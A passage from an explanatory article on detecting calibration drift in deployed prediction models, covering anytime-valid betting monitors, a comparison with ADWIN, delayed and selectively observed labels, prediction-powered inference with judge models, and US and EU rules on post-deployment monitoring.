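The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after every outcome by the ratio used in the CUSUM chart, without the logarithm. For an answer with 80% confidence, a wrong answer multiplies the stake by 1.67 and a right one by 0.83. If the model is calibrated, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.67 + 0.8 × 0.83 = 1, so the stake stays at 1 on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20, and so sets off a false alarm at that threshold, is then at most 1 in 20, or 5%.

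If the model is miscalibrated from the start and only 67% of these answers are right, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 60 answers. But if the model is well calibrated for the first 1,000 answers, the stake shrinks to almost zero, and the monitor then needs nearly 1,000 more answers to detect the same miscalibration.

In *When Your Model Stops Working*, Farran (2026) avoids this by dividing the initial stake among bets that start at every possible time. The bet that starts at observation t gets a share of 1/(t(t + 1)), and these shares add up to 1. This recovers most of the lost speed, but later bets start with very small shares. The one that starts after 1,000 answers must grow about 20 million-fold to raise an alarm on its own. In the example, this would take about 345 answers, compared with about 60 for a monitor started at the right time.

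Farran's monitor doesn't look for one particular error. It reduces each prediction and its outcome to a single number and bets that the distribution of these numbers has changed. It therefore ignores a constant calibration error, and it can raise an alarm when calibration improves. Farran tested it on 10,000 simulated data streams per scenario, each with a change after 2,500 observations. The task was to predict a continuous quantity, not a yes-or-no outcome. The most successful alternative was ADWIN, a widely used drift detector that compares older and newer data within a window of changing length:

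| | Farran's monitor | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms before the change | 3.8% | 0.9% |
| Delay after a sudden change | 77 observations | 27 observations |
| Delay after a gradual change | 189 observations | 27 observations |
| Delay after a change that began in a small part of the data | 1,919 observations | 115 observations |

ADWIN did better on every measure here, although it has no guarantee against false alarms over an unlimited period. Several other detectors did very badly with their default settings, and four of them raised false alarms in at least 90% of streams. Farran's monitor is most useful where someone must state the false-alarm rate in advance. Otherwise, a conventional detector tested on the developer's own past data may find drift sooner.

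Other monitors can help identify the kind of drift. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) presents an anytime-valid monitor for mortgages that tracks the calibration slope and ignores changes in level. A recession may raise every borrower's risk of default without changing which borrowers are riskiest. A level monitor would then raise an alarm, but a slope monitor should not. A lender who runs both could use the alarms to judge whether a new intercept is likely to be enough to fix the calibration.

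With enough data, all these tests detect errors too small to matter. Valentin therefore recommends setting a tolerance in advance. In one example, a year of temperature forecasts failed a strict calibration test but passed one that allowed an error of 2 percentage points. The test can also check only for overconfidence when underconfidence is not dangerous.

### Late and missing outcomes

Every monitoring method described so far requires observed outcomes. Levy and colleagues had to wait 28 days for each one. A ten-year cardiovascular risk prediction takes ten years to check in full, and treatment may have changed again by then. Monitoring the first year or two of follow-up gives an earlier warning but reveals less about the later years.

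When labels arrive late, a monitor that relies on them raises its alarm late by at least as long. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a classifier that received 300 cases a day while the data gradually changed. With immediate labels, the monitor raised an alarm soon after performance began to fall. With labels delayed by a month, it raised no alarm during the simulation, but the simulation covered only about 33 days, so the result is weak evidence of how well the monitor would work over a longer period.

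Inputs are available immediately and can give an earlier warning. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, uses a model to find chronically ill patients at risk of going into hospital. According to *A global log for medical AI* (2025), Clalit's monitoring system detected in mid-2023 that the results of one blood test had shifted. Clalit traced the shift to a new testing kit that its laboratories had adopted in March. The test had little influence on the predictions, so the effect was probably small. An input monitor alone cannot measure such an effect, because it doesn't use outcomes. It can also miss a change in outcomes among patients whose measurements look the same as before.

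Selective labels can create a false impression of drift. Suppose 90% of a system's answers are right, and reviewers see 5% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones because users report mistakes. Only 47% of the answers they see are right. If a more visible feedback button leads users to report 75% of the wrong answers, that figure falls to 38%, although the system has not changed. Reviewing a small random sample of all answers avoids the problem. Doctors' decisions can also distort the outcomes, since treating a patient after a warning can prevent the predicted event.

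### Combining a few true labels with many predicted ones

When checking answers is expensive, another model can label them. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes a system that uses a language model to extract diagnoses from radiologists' reports and compares them with an imaging model's predictions. According to the review, these labels can also be wrong, so the monitor may detect labelling errors instead of the imaging model's errors.

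Prediction-powered inference uses a small sample of true labels to correct an error rate estimated from predicted labels. It adds the difference between the true and predicted error rates in that sample to the original estimate. Suppose a judge model marks 12% of 1,500 unchecked answers as wrong. People check another 100 randomly chosen answers and find 20 wrong, while the judge marks 14 of the same 100 as wrong. The corrected estimate is 12% + (20% − 14%) = 18%.

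The correction removes the judge's bias on average, however good or bad the judge is, but a good judge also makes the estimate more precise. If the judge and the human checkers agree on 90 of the 100 answers, the standard error falls from 4.0 percentage points with the human labels alone to about 3.2, which would otherwise take about 155 human labels. The same method can estimate the average gap between confidence and accuracy, because that is also an average over answers.

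*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combined this method with an anytime-valid test. In one experiment, a small language model answered benchmark questions, with 1 true label and 15 unlabelled questions at each step. The questions became harder at step 200, and the average error since the start exceeded the permitted limit at step 280. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 for a monitor that used only the true labels. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the alarm came at about step 450.

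The savings are modest. Even with the best judge, the alarm came 170 steps after the error had passed the limit. Part of the delay arises because the monitor averages the error over the whole period since the start, so good early results can hide recent bad ones. The experiment monitored accuracy, not calibration. When the researchers monitored the Brier score in a test on images, the alarm came at about step 760 instead of 790. In their other image test, a monitor with no true labels failed to raise an alarm.

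### AI systems in use

A hospital's patients usually change gradually, but a company can replace a language model overnight. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 was given a radiology exam twice, several months apart, and its answers to 25.5% of the questions changed. GPT-4 is now old, but the same can happen to any product that relies on a model another company updates.

A planned model replacement is easier to handle than gradual drift because its date is known. The developer can run the new version on a set of labelled questions before switching and fit a new calibration map if necessary. An ordinary statistical test is enough because there is only one comparison. Any chart that monitors live use should then restart from zero, because its history describes the old version.

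Running the same labelled questions regularly also helps to find the cause of an alarm. If calibration gets worse on these questions, the model or its prompt has probably changed. If calibration gets worse only on a random sample of live answers, users are probably asking different questions, or the correct answers to some questions have changed. The live sample is still necessary because the fixed set does not contain users' new questions.

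Monitoring is often divided between organisations. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) assigns drift and system stability to developers, and safety in daily use to hospitals. Neither may then be able to measure calibration, because the developer lacks the patient outcomes and the hospital may not see the confidence scores. If the developer supplied the scores, a hospital could run the CUSUM chart without access to the model, since the chart needs only predictions and outcomes.

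*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) framework for medical software and the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk framework both call for continued performance evaluation. Practice has lagged behind this guidance. The paper cites a 2021 review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. The number of devices has grown quickly since then. The FDA's list contained 1,016 by March 2025, according to Guan and colleagues.

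The law can also affect which updating schedule is practical. In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to a device and how the manufacturer will test them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. Such a plan suits a yearly refit or a new intercept after an alarm, because both are easy to describe in advance. A plan is harder to write for a model whose coefficients change after each new patient.

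Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act instead requires providers of systems classed as high-risk to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime, once the high-risk rules apply to it. The article does not mention calibration. A provider that tracked only accuracy could miss the kind of drift found in the kidney-injury models, whose ability to rank patients by risk held up for nine years while their predicted probabilities drifted.
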